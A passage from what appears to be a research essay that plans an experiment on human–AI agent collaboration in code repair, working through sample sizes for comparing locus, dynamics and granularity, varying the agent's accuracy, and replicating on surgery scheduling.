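The experiment would be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size g at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a comparison needs about

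n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

people. For an effect of 0.23, the size of the average loss in the 2024 analysis, this is about 300. Comparing the three values of locus therefore takes about 900 developers, or 75 per version. The same 900 people also serve for the comparisons of dynamics and granularity, which is the main economy of such a design. Testing whether the effect of granularity depends on dynamics is harder. An interaction of the same size requires about four times as many people as a comparison of two groups, or roughly 2,400. Researchers shouldn't skip this, because the combined effects in Kaber's experiment did not add up.

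The agent's accuracy should vary too. Half the teams could work with an agent that is better than most developers at these repairs, and half with one that is worse. Researchers could then check whether the best locus depends on who is more skilled, as the bird and hotel results suggest it might.

The researchers should also test whether the classification predicts anything useful, because significant differences alone wouldn't establish that. They could make two forecasts of how well teams they have not yet studied will perform. The first would use only the type of fault, the developer's experience and the agent's accuracy, and the second would add the three dimensions. The dimensions have predictive value if the second forecast is clearly more accurate.

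Jamieson and Skraaning would probably expect little from this experiment, because they doubt that more detailed models of this kind will predict better than the old ones. They prefer to build up knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulators. Repeating the experiment on a second task, such as planning a hospital's operating schedule, would test their doubt. If the best of the 12 versions for repairing code were among the worst for scheduling surgery, designers would have to test each arrangement on their own task before choosing one.
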